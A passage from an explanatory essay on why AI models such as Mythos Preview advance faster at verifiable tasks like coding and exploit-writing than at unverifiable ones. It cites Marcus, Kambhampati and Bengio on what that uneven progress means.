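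A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. Writing an exploit takes rare skill, but running it quickly shows whether it works. Many professionals can write a report recommending a new business strategy, but it may take years to find out whether the advice was good. Mythos Preview's success does suggest that skill at programming transfers to hacking, but the two fields are closely related, and a model can check its work in both by running code.

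Marcus disputes the broader inference. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, he said that Mythos wasn't a general intelligence and wasn't even better at biology than its predecessor. Biology is only one field and can't settle the question, but a model that was better at everything should have improved there too.

To explain uneven progress, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that coding and mathematics give developers clear signals for training, because code runs or fails and proofs are right or wrong. He, Stechly and Valmeekam noted in a 2025 paper that most documented advances by reasoning models are on tasks with formal verifiers. But progress is also easiest to measure on those tasks, so models may have improved elsewhere without researchers finding a good way to show it.

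People can also make the opposite mistake. Kambhampati warned in 2024 that where nobody can write a sound verifier, as with essays, people can more easily mistake a language model for a competent critic. A model that writes a persuasive plan in such a field may therefore look more capable than it is.

Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sees models like Mythos as a reason for international institutions to cooperate urgently on AI's potential dangers. That case doesn't depend on Miessler's prediction, because attacks on software are already an international problem, whether or not the same models become equally good at work that no program can check.
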